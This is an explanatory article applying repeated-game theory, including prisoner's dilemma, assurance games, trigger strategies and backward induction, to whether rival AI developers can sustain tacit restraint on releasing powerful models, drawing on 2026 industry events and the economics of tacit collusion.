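# Game theory of tacit restraint on AI release timing

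## Release restraint without an agreement

Tacit restraint on AI release timing is the practice of holding back a finished AI model in the expectation that rival companies will do the same, without any agreement or direct communication between them. In the simplest case, two companies have each trained a model that they could release tomorrow. Each thinks a few more months of testing would be worthwhile and would rather wait if the other waits, but neither knows whether the other will. They don't ask each other, partly because a competition authority might investigate the contact, so each watches the other and decides independently.

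Whether companies in that position will keep waiting is a question for game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It became a practical question in 2026. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that two leading American developers each had unreleased models far more powerful than any they offered the public, and that people inside both companies were debating whether to stop releasing their best models altogether.

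### Tacit, announced and agreed restraint

In a limited release, a company makes a model available only to selected outside users. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, which it gave to a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies because the model was good at hacking. Two days later, Axios' *OpenAI plans new product for cybersecurity use* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalizing a product for a similarly small set of partners.

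That may have been tacit restraint, but the same facts fit two companies that were each alarmed by their own model and would have waited even without a rival. Restraint is tacit, in the sense used here, only if a company waits partly because of what it expects its rivals to do. Outsiders can rarely see a company's reasons. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the lull of August 2026 to a motor race under a yellow flag. He noted that no formal agreement lay behind it and listed several more ordinary explanations: the companies might be short of computing power, trying to rein in spending before selling shares to the public, or trying to shut out smaller competitors.

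In announced restraint, a company publicly declares what it will do and invites others to match it. For example, in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and called on governments to require the same of its rivals (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei, 2026). Two months later, he wrote that he expects such steps to spread because recruits and customers favour the company with the better practice, and the others copy it to win them back (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also supported voluntary slowdowns, which he hopes will become commonplace until the industry has shared safety standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Such statements communicate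 something to rivals, which tacit restraint by definition does not, but they bind at most the speaker.

An explicit agreement requires the parties to exchange promises. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that six companies signed one at the White House on 29 September 2026. The single-page agreement calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", and President Trump called it "morally binding". It covers how the companies police themselves, not when they release. An agreement that limited the pace of competition would be harder to reach, since Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and would need government support.

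### Releasing, training and internal use

In 2026, developers began using "pacing" for any deliberate slowing of capability gains, including delayed releases, slower training and limits on internal use. OpenAI did all three that August. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, had "critical" cyber capabilities, and that it would expand testing before any release, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, and a hold on the largest run the company had planned. OpenAI had also suspended many internal workloads until they met stricter security rules, which limited what its own staff could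 do with the model. The company attributed Astra's delay to its own safety rules, so the delay counts as tacit restraint only to the extent that OpenAI was also relying on its rivals to wait.

A company can keep a model from the public while using it full time to build its successor. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects this to become normal, because a public release requires safeguards, interfaces and legal work that slow a company down, and reaching far more capable systems first is worth more. He proposes barring developers from using a model to build the next one until the public has had it for at least 90 days. If he is right about the incentives, a developer that delays release loses little besides some sales, and a rival that sees no release cannot conclude that the developer has slowed down. Keeping a model internal also "doesn't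 make it safe," as an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills.

Limited release is a middle option between waiting and releasing. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a developer that must choose when defenders and attackers of computer systems each get a new model. Defenders take longer to benefit because they must build and test a repair, while attackers only have to turn the flaw into a weapon, so a head start helps defenders. Giving them one was the developer's best choice in 80 to 95 percent of the paper's calibrated runs. Language models supplied the estimates used for calibration, so the percentages are uncertain, but the reasoning about repair times does not depend on those estimates.

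### Who the developers are

A frontier developer is a company that can build models near the highest existing capability. In December 2026, the leading ones in the United States are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also compete. All five signed the White House document, and the sixth signatory, Nvidia, makes the chips they use. Microsoft and Amazon invest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the two investors' chief executives have said they can accept others taking the lead, as Siegler noted.

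The Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, are best known for open-weight models. They publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, these models are closing the gap with the American ones and putting advanced capabilities beyond the control of any single company or government. Restraint among the American companies therefore has to hold even though these competitors have signed nothing in Washington and nobody can recall the models they release.

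### The model from price competition

Economists developed the theory of unspoken restraint for prices, where they call it tacit collusion. Firms keep prices high without talking because each expects the others to respond if it cuts its own. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) stress that tacit collusion need not involve any communication and that "tacit coordination" might be a better legal term.

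Their basic example has two firms that sell the same product at the same cost. If they compete hard, the price falls to cost and neither makes a profit. If both charge a high price instead, they split a profit of π in each period. A firm that slightly undercuts the other takes every customer and all of π for one period, but its rival then starts a price war that eliminates the profit from the next period on. This is a repeated game because the firms face the same choice every period and each can respond to what the other did earlier. Each firm follows a trigger strategy, keeping its price high until the other cuts and then cutting its own.

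Whether the threat of a price war is enough depends on the discount factor, δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a firm puts on next period's payoff relative to this period's. With a δ of 0.9, a euro next period is worth 90 cents now. Keeping the price high is at least as good as cheating if

π/2 × (1 + δ + δ² + …) ≥ π

and this holds whenever δ is at least one half. Patient firms keep the price up and impatient ones cheat. The punishment also has to be believable, which means that it must hurt the cheat enough and that the other firm must find it worth carrying out when the time comes.

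The firms still have to settle on the same high price without discussing it. This is easier with a focal point, which is an option, such as a round number, that players choose without talking because each expects the others to notice it. For AI releases, a well-known danger threshold or the end of an outside evaluation might serve as a focal point. Ivaldi and colleagues add that a focal point becomes harder to find as the number of firms grows, and harder still when the firms differ from one another.

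Much of this applies to release dates. A developer that releases while the others wait gains now but may lose later. It can understand this without talking to its rivals, and its choice depends partly on its patience. But a release is much harder to reverse than a price cut. A shop can raise its price again within days, and a price war can end with both firms back where they began. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies. One that runs the model on its own computers can switch it off, but by then its customers and rivals know what the model can do. The first open-weight release of a given model therefore ends restraint on that model permanently, and the game can repeat only across successive models. Rivals may also respond more slowly, because a shop can match a price cut the same afternoon, whereas a developer can match a release only if it has a comparable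 model ready.

Technical change also weakens the threat of retaliation, because firms that may not be around for the punishment have less to fear from it. Few markets change as fast as the one for AI models. Ivaldi and colleagues show that if an outside innovator has a probability ρ of driving both firms out of the market in each period, collusion requires a discount factor of at least 1/(2(1 − ρ)). The minimum is 0.5 with no such risk and rises to 0.625 when ρ is 0.2.

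The comparison also fails on who gains. Price wars hurt firms but mostly help their customers, and competition law exists to keep that kind of rivalry going. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, contrasts this with a race in which companies skimp on safety to be first. Such a race can leave both the public and the companies worse off. The same logic that makes tacit collusion a worry in the cement market could therefore make tacit restraint welcome in AI, provided the danger is real.

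### The payoffs

The table gives one developer's four possible payoffs from waiting or releasing. Its rival faces the same payoffs. The numbers are illustrative and have no particular unit.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer waits** | R = 4 | S = 0 |
| **Developer releases** | T = 5 | P = 2 |

If both developers wait, each gets a payoff of 4, because the models come out later and better tested, and neither developer loses ground to the other. If both release, each gets 2. If only one releases, it gets 5 because it has the market to itself for a while, and the other gets 0. Game theorists call it defection when one developer releases while the other waits.

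Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation between AI companies more likely. Four correspond to payoffs in this table: large shared gains from cooperating (a high R), limited losses for a company that shows restraint when its rival does not (an S that is not too low), small gains from exploiting a careful rival (a low T), and heavy shared losses when everybody defects (a low P). The fifth factor, trust, concerns what each developer believes the other will do.

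Suppose the two developers make this choice once and never meet again. If the rival waits, releasing brings 5 and waiting brings 4. If the rival releases, releasing brings 2 and waiting brings 0. Releasing is better whatever the rival does, so both release and get 2 each, although each would have had 4 if both had waited. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) reduces to two inequalities: each player gets more by defecting, whatever the others do, yet all would do better if all cooperated. Both releasing is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither developer can gain by changing its own choice alone.

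The second inequality, that mutual restraint is better for both players than mutual release, does not always hold. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used single-round payoffs of 2 each for two reckless players and 1 each for two careful ones, so both players preferred mutual recklessness. Over the whole race, mutual caution became better only when the private risk that built up from unsafe play could exceed about 13 percent. Likewise, two AI companies have no reason to want restraint if both earn more by releasing than by waiting and neither is harmed.

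The game changes if T falls from 5 to 3 and the other payoffs stay the same. T might be lower because the lone releaser expects to share in the harm its model does. If the rival releases, releasing is still better, by 2 to 0. But if the rival waits, waiting now brings 4 and releasing only 3. Each side's best choice now depends on what the other does, and there are two equilibria, one in which both wait and one in which both release. This is the assurance game, also known as the stag hunt or trust dilemma. The two companies described at the start are in this position, since each would rather wait if the other does. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that states racing to build superintelligent AI are in a game of this kind and have mistaken it for a prisoner's dilemma.

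An assurance game does not guarantee a good result. With T at 3, a developer that thinks its rival has a one in two chance of waiting expects 2 from waiting and 2.5 from releasing, so it releases. Waiting has the higher expected payoff only if the developer puts that chance above two in three. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) describes the same tendency in stag hunts generally, where players who are unsure of each other tend to take the safer option with the lower payoff.

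Public debate tends to confuse the two games. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework able to slow development, and acknowledged that competitive pressure keeps any one company from easing off alone. Axios called this the classic prisoner's dilemma, in which all may be safer if everyone slows down but whoever slows alone risks defeat. Both conditions also hold in the assurance game. They correspond to R > P and S < P in the table, and lowering T changes neither. The games differ in whether a developer would still release if it were sure that all the others were waiting, and the petitioners' complaint about competitive pressure doesn't settle that.

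### Four views

One view is that repeated competition can sustain restraint even when T is 5, because the same companies compete again with every new model and can respond to a rival's release with their own. Another is that shared fear of harm can sustain it, by making a lone release so unattractive that each developer prefers to wait if the others wait. A third is that the advantage of releasing first destroys restraint. Supporters of this view can cite *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which models AI releases as a preemption game, where each side moves early to avoid being beaten, and finds that Anthropic's median frontier release came one week after a rival's. A fourth is that restraint serves the companies' own interests and may break competition law. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) lends this suspicion some support by observing that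 the company calling loudest for a slower race was the one winning it.

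## The case that repeated competition can sustain restraint

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete again with every new generation of models, and each can guess who its main rivals will be next time. A developer that releases while the others wait may win customers for a few months, but it then faces the same rivals, who no longer have a reason to wait. A developer that expects this must weigh the customers it would win now against all the later generations in which nobody waits.

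According to this argument, repeated competition can sustain restraint even if the developers are entirely selfish, don't fear the technology, and face the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. They only have to see what the others release, be able to respond, and care enough about later generations of AI.

### How patient a developer must be

This example uses the payoffs from the earlier table, R = 4, T = 5, P = 2 and S = 0, and treats each model generation as one period. Both developers follow the trigger strategy, so after a breach they release in every later generation.

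A developer that keeps waiting gets R in every period. Discounted to the present, this is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

A developer that releases now gets T once. Its rival releases from the next period on, so from then on it gets P:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ)

Waiting is at least as good if the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ turns this into R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and solving for δ gives

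δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the payoffs in the table, the minimum δ is (5 − 4)/(5 − 2), or 1/3. A developer with a δ of 0.5 gets 8 from waiting and 7 from releasing, so it waits. With a δ of 0.2, it gets 5 from waiting and 5.5 from releasing, so it releases. The comparison is the same in every generation, so a developer that would not gain by releasing in this generation would not gain by releasing in a later one either.

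*Playing Against the Machine* (2026), an experiment in which people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an AI, uses the same formula. Its payoffs of R = 30, T = 37 and P = 17 give a minimum δ of 0.35. Here δ is the probability that the game continues after each round, which is 0.8. This is well above the minimum, so cooperation is possible.

S does not appear in the formula because two developers that both follow the trigger strategy, and know it, never expect to wait while the other releases. Real developers do worry about that, so the formula describes existing restraint better than it describes how restraint starts.

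A minimum of 1/3 is easy to meet if δ reflects only the cost of money. Ivaldi and colleagues note that δ then equals 1/(1 + the interest rate per period). A company that pays 20 percent a year for capital and faces a new model generation every six months has a δ of about 0.91, so ordinary impatience would not explain a failure of restraint among such companies.

### Friedman's result and the folk theorem

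Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, showed more generally that in an endlessly repeated game, patient enough players can sustain any outcome they all prefer to a Nash equilibrium of the single round. They do this by returning to that equilibrium permanently after any breach. Mutual waiting qualifies here because it gives each developer 4, while mutual release gives each 2.

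The threat is believable because mutual release is already an equilibrium of the single round, so nobody has to sacrifice anything to punish. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, note that Friedman explicitly claimed only a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. His strategies also satisfy subgame perfection, a stricter test that requires that players would want to carry out every threat if the occasion arose.

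Under the folk theorem, patient enough players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the others can force on it. In the release game that payoff is 2, since a developer can always get at least 2 by releasing. Rivals who can punish only through their choice of release date therefore have no harsher punishment than mutual release, so no other strategy can bring the minimum δ for mutual waiting below 1/3.

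Under the same theorem, restraint is only one of several possible equilibria. Racing is another, however patient the developers are, because if each expects the other to release in every generation, each does best by releasing too. One developer could also release alone in every tenth generation while the other always waited, which would give them averages of 4.1 and 3.6, both well above 2. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory gives little guidance on which equilibrium an industry will reach. An industry that is already racing may continue to race even if every company in it is patient enough to stop.

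In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two AI firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research moves ahead at a steady speed. When the better of the firms' AI models gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is not too high, the firms can keep pace with safety research forever if and only if each earns at least as much when both keep pace as when both race. They can enforce this with a trigger strategy, in which both race forever after either one departs from that pace. But over a middle range of risk, racing is also an equilibrium, and neither firm can reach the better outcome by slowing down alone.

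The model is about the speed of development, but its condition also applies to release dates. Repetition can protect restraint only if the companies already prefer it to unrestrained competition.

### More rivals, slower responses and the chance of an ending

The minimum of 1/3 depends on three generous assumptions: there are two developers, a response comes in the very next generation, and the contest never ends.

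Suppose that n equal developers share a profit of π in each generation while all of them wait. A lone releaser takes the whole of π once, and competition then wipes out everyone's profit. R is now π/n, T is π and P is zero, so the formula becomes

δ ≥ (n − 1)/n

With two developers, the minimum δ is 0.5, as in the price example, and it rises to 0.67 with three and 0.75 with four. Ivaldi and colleagues explain that an extra rival makes restraint harder in two ways, because each firm has more customers to steal and a smaller share to protect. When shares are unequal, a firm with a share s needs a δ of at least 1 − s, so a developer with a tenth of the market would need 0.9. Whether everyone can wait therefore depends on the weakest serious competitor, which has the least to lose. The winner-take-all assumption behind these figures is severe. Many customers would not switch over a few months'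 lead, which lowers both T and the minimum δ.

The threat of new entrants also makes restraint harder to sustain. If a newcomer enters with probability μ in each period and competes the profit away, two incumbents need a discount factor δ of at least 1/(2 − μ), which is 0.67 when μ is one half. The incumbents have less reason to protect future profits that they may lose anyway. Chinese developers of open-weight models could be such newcomers for the American companies.

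Now suppose that rivals answer a breach only after k periods. The lone releaser collects T for all of that time, and the condition becomes

δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the table's payoffs, the minimum δ rises from 0.33 to 0.58 if the response takes two generations and to 0.76 if it takes four. The threat still deters a developer with a δ of 0.9 even if the response takes ten generations. With four equal developers and a winner-take-all prize, the threat deters that developer only if the response takes two generations or fewer.

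The US government has bought vaccines in bulk to make it harder for suppliers to collude, according to Ivaldi and colleagues. This made the auctions larger and less frequent, so a bidder had more to gain from undercutting its rivals and less to fear from retaliation. Large, rare model releases weaken restraint in the same way, while frequent small ones help sustain it by giving rivals an early chance to respond.

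Fudenberg and Koh studied a delay of this kind by letting each firm hide its progress until it deploys a model. During the delay, a firm can race unseen and build a lead that its rival's later racing does not remove. Such a lead is worse for restraint than a slow response, because punishment never removes all of the defector's gain. In the paper's middle range of danger, pacing survives only if the delay is below a certain limit.

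The contest may also end, with some probability h in each period. Next period's payoff then counts only if the contest continues, so δ(1 − h) replaces δ in every formula. The earlier comparison with price competition included one way the contest could end, displacement by an outside innovator. An AI contest could also end if one developer builds a system that improves itself too fast for anyone to catch up, a government takes over release decisions, or funding runs out.

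The table gives the smallest δ at which restraint holds. "Slow" means rivals respond after two generations instead of one, and "risky" means the contest has a 20 percent chance of ending in each generation.

| | Neither | Slow | Risky | Slow and risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two developers, payoffs 4, 5, 2 and 0** | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| **Two equal developers, winner takes all** | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
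| **Four equal developers, winner takes all** | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.94 | Impossible |

If h is above one quarter, four equal developers competing for a winner-take-all prize cannot sustain restraint, however patient they are, even if they respond promptly. We should therefore expect restraint to fail if AI development is a short race with only a few generations left, but not if ordinary competition will continue for decades.

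Growth has the opposite effect. If payoffs grow by a fraction g each period, later periods matter more, and δ(1 + g) replaces δ. Growth of 25 percent per generation exactly cancels a 20 percent chance that the game will end. Growth therefore makes restraint easier to sustain in a young industry, although Ivaldi and colleagues warn that fast-growing markets also tend to attract newcomers.

The minimum δ also depends on whether an early release changes who wins. Ivaldi and colleagues consider a market in which one of two firms may make an innovation that drives out the other. The value of that prize does not affect the minimum δ in their model, because a firm has the same chance of winning it whether or not it has cheated. If releasing early improved a developer's chance of making the decisive advance, the prize would give it a reason to release early, and the minimum δ would rise.

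### What the punishment would be

Developers would punish a release by releasing what they had held back, but only if it paid them to do so.

With the table's payoffs, a developer does better by answering a rival's release, which brings 2, than by continuing to wait, which brings 0. But suppose one developer expects that releasing its own model would reduce its payoff by 3 through harm and legal liability, and its rival has no such worry. If the rival releases, the careful developer gets −1 by responding and 0 by waiting, so it waits. A rival that knows this can release in every generation without fear, so the threat of responding is weakest when a cautious developer faces a careless one.

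Fudenberg and Koh's result has the same limit. It assumes the risk of disaster is low enough that racing remains a firm's best response to a racing rival. If the risk were higher, a firm's threat to race forever would not be credible.

The punishment in a trigger strategy also harms the public, because a second dangerous model adds to whatever harm the first one does. The strategy therefore risks causing the outcome that restraint was supposed to prevent. The extra harm may be small if the first release has already given attackers the same abilities. It is larger if the two models are dangerous in different ways, or if the second developer cuts its testing short to respond quickly.

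It is also not obvious that anyone would punish a breach forever, since both developers would do better by returning to a shared wait. A developer that expects its rivals to forgive it has little to fear. A short punishment is more credible and deters nearly as well. Compared with waiting, releasing alone raises a developer's payoff by 1, and each generation of mutual release lowers it by 2. One generation of punishment is therefore enough if δ is at least 0.5, and two are enough if δ is at least 0.37, while permanent punishment requires at least 0.33.

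Fudenberg and Maskin describe more elaborate schemes in which the other players punish a defector just long enough to wipe out its gain, and then punish anyone who failed to join in. AI companies would find this difficult because each would have to judge when the punishment was over without talking to the others.

A narrower response might avoid most of the harm. In a European case against the shipping group Compagnie Maritime Belge, which Ivaldi and colleagues mention, shipping lines allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete directly with one company's vessels. An AI developer could likewise cut its prices, or launch a safe product aimed at the defector's main business, while still holding back its dangerous model. That would hurt the defector without adding to the danger, though a well-funded defector might tolerate the losses.

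People seem to act more recklessly after their opponents do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had. The experimenters looked for this pattern only after finding no support for their preregistered hypotheses, so the result needs to be replicated. Participants also faced an easier choice than real developers do, because unsafe development put only their own winnings at risk.

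### When the temptation is greatest

The analysis so far has assumed that every generation is worth the same. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, let demand vary and found that firms in tacit collusion are often most tempted to cheat when demand is high. An earlier version, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), sets out the reasoning. At the start of each period, N firms see how strong demand is. A firm that undercuts the rest takes all of their sales, so it gains N − 1 times the profit it would have made that period by colluding. That gain grows with demand, but the punishment does not, because it comes in later periods, when demand will on average be ordinary.

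Above a certain level of demand, a firm gains more from cheating than it loses from the punishment. The firms in the model foresee this and charge less than the full collusive price in good times to keep cheating unattractive. Ivaldi and colleagues calculate that for two firms that cannot adjust in this way, the minimum δ rises from 0.5 to 0.6 if demand swings 50 percent above and below its average. Predictable swings make collusion harder to sustain than random ones do, because a firm at the peak knows that its rivals will be punishing it in a slump, when it has less to lose.

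The months before a company's initial public offering are a boom of this kind. A lead in the rankings could raise the share price, and the company goes public only once. If everything in the current generation counts m times as much as usual, the company gains m by breaking the wait now and still loses 2δ/(1 − δ) from the punishment. With a δ of 0.5 that loss is 2, so restraint holds if the stakes double but fails if they triple. With a δ of 0.9 the loss is 18, so restraint fails only if m is greater than 18. Owners who plan to sell their shares soon after the offering may be much less patient than a δ of 0.9 implies.

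A coming share sale also makes a mistake more damaging to the developer. If a rushed model helped someone carry out a serious attack a week before the sale, that damage would be multiplied by m too. The sale could therefore give a developer a reason to delay a model it thinks is dangerous.

Restraint may also weaken under this sort of pressure without collapsing, as it does among the firms in Rotemberg and Saloner's model. Developers might wait two months instead of six, or offer a limited release, then return to longer waits once the shares were sold.

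The historical evidence is mixed. Rotemberg and Saloner found support for their theory in the American railways of the 1880s, the car industry of the 1950s and the price of cement, which tended to fall when demand was strong. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, which examined prices and margins in manufacturing, found little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions. But it did find that prices moved against the business cycle more in high-margin industries than in others, as the theory predicts. There is therefore better evidence that restraint weakens when demand is strong than that it breaks down suddenly.

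### Reputation with recruits, customers and regulators

Even if no rival would retaliate against an early release, waiting can also benefit a company by improving its reputation with people outside the contest. Engineers may prefer to work for a developer they consider responsible, large customers may trust it with more sensitive work, and regulators may watch it less closely.

Suppose this standing is worth an extra b to a developer in each generation it waits. The minimum δ then falls from 1/3 to (1 − b)/3, so a b of 0.5 halves it. Once b exceeds 1, the developer prefers to wait whenever its rival waits, even without any threat, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Once b exceeds 2, the developer waits even if its rival releases, so its restraint no longer depends on a tacit understanding between them.

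Amodei expects good practices to spread because of what he has seen in Anthropic's own recruiting. He wrote that many of the company's thousands of recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this process a "Race to the Top".

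This mechanism has clear advantages over retaliation as a way to enforce good conduct. It works between model generations, and it harms only the company that lags behind, not the public. But the evidence for it is one chief executive's account of his own company's success. It should work best for practices that are cheap to copy. A company can hire outside evaluators without losing sales, but a company that delays a release loses revenue every month, and some recruits would rather work wherever the best model is available.

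Amodei also concedes that although a company has more power to raise its rivals' standards when it is in the lead, being in the lead speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that by racing to build superintelligence in order to set an example, Anthropic leads its rivals to copy the race as well as the example. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, and he notes that by Amodei's own account a company can set an example from second place.

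The race experiment gives Mowshowitz some support. Players who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead. A company that leads to set a standard puts its competitors behind, the position in which players tended to take more risks.

Mowshowitz also doubts that what candidates say is a reliable signal. A candidate who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is known for, so other companies may overestimate how much recruits care about it. He still expects the effect to be good in most cases. But a practice that spreads through a misunderstanding could disappear once companies notice that they are losing few recruits over it.

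### If everyone knows the last round

Except for those about reputation, these results all depend on there always being a next generation to protect. Suppose everyone knows the tenth generation will be the last. There is no later generation in which to punish a release, so both developers release in the tenth. In the ninth, both know they will release in the tenth whatever they do now, so waiting can't preserve restraint and they release then too. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to every earlier generation, so it rules out restraint entirely, however patient the developers are.

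*Reputation and Repeated Games* describes the best-known version, economist Reinhard Selten's chain store paradox. A chain store faces a new competitor in one market after another and wants to deter the later ones by fighting the first. But everyone knows it will accommodate the last competitor, because by then it has nobody left to deter. It therefore gains nothing by fighting the second-to-last either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first.

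This objection is more serious for AI than for cement. Cement makers have no reason to think any particular year will be their last, but some AI developers expect a generation of models that can build its own successors, after which rivals may be unable to catch the leader. If the companies agreed on which generation that would be, it would be the last round.

One reply is that nobody knows when the competition will end. If each generation has a constant chance h of being the last, another is always possible, and the earlier condition on δ(1 − h) applies. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible. The players can cooperate even if they know when the game will end, as long as they aren't completely sure what the others know about it.

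The reply is weaker if the chance that the contest ends rises over time. With the table's payoffs, restraint is impossible once h stays above two thirds. If all the developers expect h to pass that level at the tenth generation and stay there, they will all release from the tenth onward. The tenth then acts as a known last round, even though nobody knows when the contest will end, and restraint unravels from there back to the start.

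Another reply is that developers are unsure what kind of rival they face. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) suppose that one player sees a small probability q that the other always plays tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying its opponent's last move. If the other player is actually calculating, it has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat, because its first unprovoked defection would reveal that it isn't committed to that strategy, and both would then defect until the end. So it cooperates, and its opponent gains by cooperating too, even if the opponent is fairly sure it is facing an imitator. Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that depends on q and the payoffs but not on the length of the game.

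The limit can be large. Rescaling the release game to fit the model of Kreps and colleagues, with mutual waiting worth 1 and mutual release worth 0, makes T equal to 1.5 and S equal to −1. If q is one in ten, their proof guarantees that the calculating player will imitate tit-for-tat only while more than 72 rounds remain. If q is one half, the limit is 16 rounds. They say that these limits are loose and that cooperation should last much longer than the proof guarantees. But the contest may last only ten generations, or rounds, which is too few for either guarantee to apply.

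Experiments are more encouraging. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the theory directly and found that it predicted behaviour well. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) gets cooperation in a game of known length H by a different route. It assumes that each player follows the trigger strategy with the same probability at every point in the game, and finds that full cooperation holds if

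(H − 1)(R − P) ≥ 2(T − R)

With the table's payoffs, two rounds are enough to sustain restraint. But players in this model, unlike real companies, cannot decide to defect only in the last round, which is the step that starts the unravelling.

Doubt about how a rival will behave can also destroy restraint. Fudenberg and Maskin show that almost any outcome can arise in a long game of known length, depending on what kind of irrationality the players suspect in each other. A developer has reason to wait if it suspects that its rival is playing tit-for-tat, but it might instead suspect that its rival will never wait.

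*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models suspicion between two firms that advance a dangerous technology until they choose to stop for good. A rational firm would prefer to stop if the other did, but neither firm is sure that the other is rational rather than a type that never stops. When trust in the other's rationality is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria. When it is high, two rational firms almost never race forever.

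Fudenberg and Koh open with an exchange from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and Amodei said he would prefer that as well. Both answers depended on the others actually stopping. In the model, two firms that have enough doubt that the other will stop race to the end, even when both are rational.

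## The case that shared fear of harm can sustain restraint

Hassabis and Amodei have both said they would prefer to stop if every competitor stopped. A chief executive who sincerely holds that preference does not need the threat of retaliation to keep waiting, because releasing while the others wait would leave the company worse off. On this view, enough fear of what a model might do puts every developer in that position. Restraint can then last even in a final generation of models, when no later round remains in which to punish a breach.

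### When fear outweighs the gain from going first

A developer that releases alone gains customers, but it also suffers some of the harm its model does. Its payoff is

T = R + α − sH

Here α is the first-mover advantage, the gain from releasing before rivals. H is the expected harm the release does to everyone, and s is the share of that harm the developer bears. The developer does worse by releasing alone than by waiting with the others when sH is greater than α.

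In the earlier table, R is 4. If α is 1 and the developer bears none of the harm, T is 5 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the release would do expected harm H of 20 and the developer would bear a tenth of it, T falls to 3, below R, and the game becomes an assurance game. The game changes when the developer's share of the harm, s, exceeds α/H, here 5 percent. A developer that bears 4 percent still gains 0.2 by releasing, even though the expected harm is 20.

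A company's restraint therefore depends less on the size of the danger than on how much of the harm the company itself bears. Customers, courts and regulators make it bear some of the harm by refusing to buy, awarding damages or imposing fines. Askell and colleagues argue that these pressures are weaker in AI than in most industries. Buyers can't easily tell how safe a model is, so they don't pay less for a dangerous one. Much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product, and some of it, such as a general loss of trust in what appears online, is too diffuse to blame on one company. Drug companies also profit from being first, and Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason they don't race to the bottom on safety is that the law and the market make them bear more of the harm their failures cause.

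A company also cannot lose more than it owns. If a disaster has probability q and would bankrupt a company worth V, the company's expected financial loss is qV. A company worth $500 billion that sees a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a disaster has an expected loss of $500 million, whether the disaster would cost the world $1 trillion or $50 trillion. A first-mover advantage of $600 million would outweigh that loss.

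This limit applies to shareholders' money, but the people who run AI companies may have other reasons to be afraid. Askell and colleagues treat a company that cares only about profit as a worst case, since employees and executives often care what their products do. Bankruptcy law also doesn't protect executives who think a model could kill everyone, themselves included. Fear may therefore restrain companies most when they expect a harm that they would have to pay for or that nobody would escape. It should work less well for a medium-sized disaster that mostly hurts strangers.

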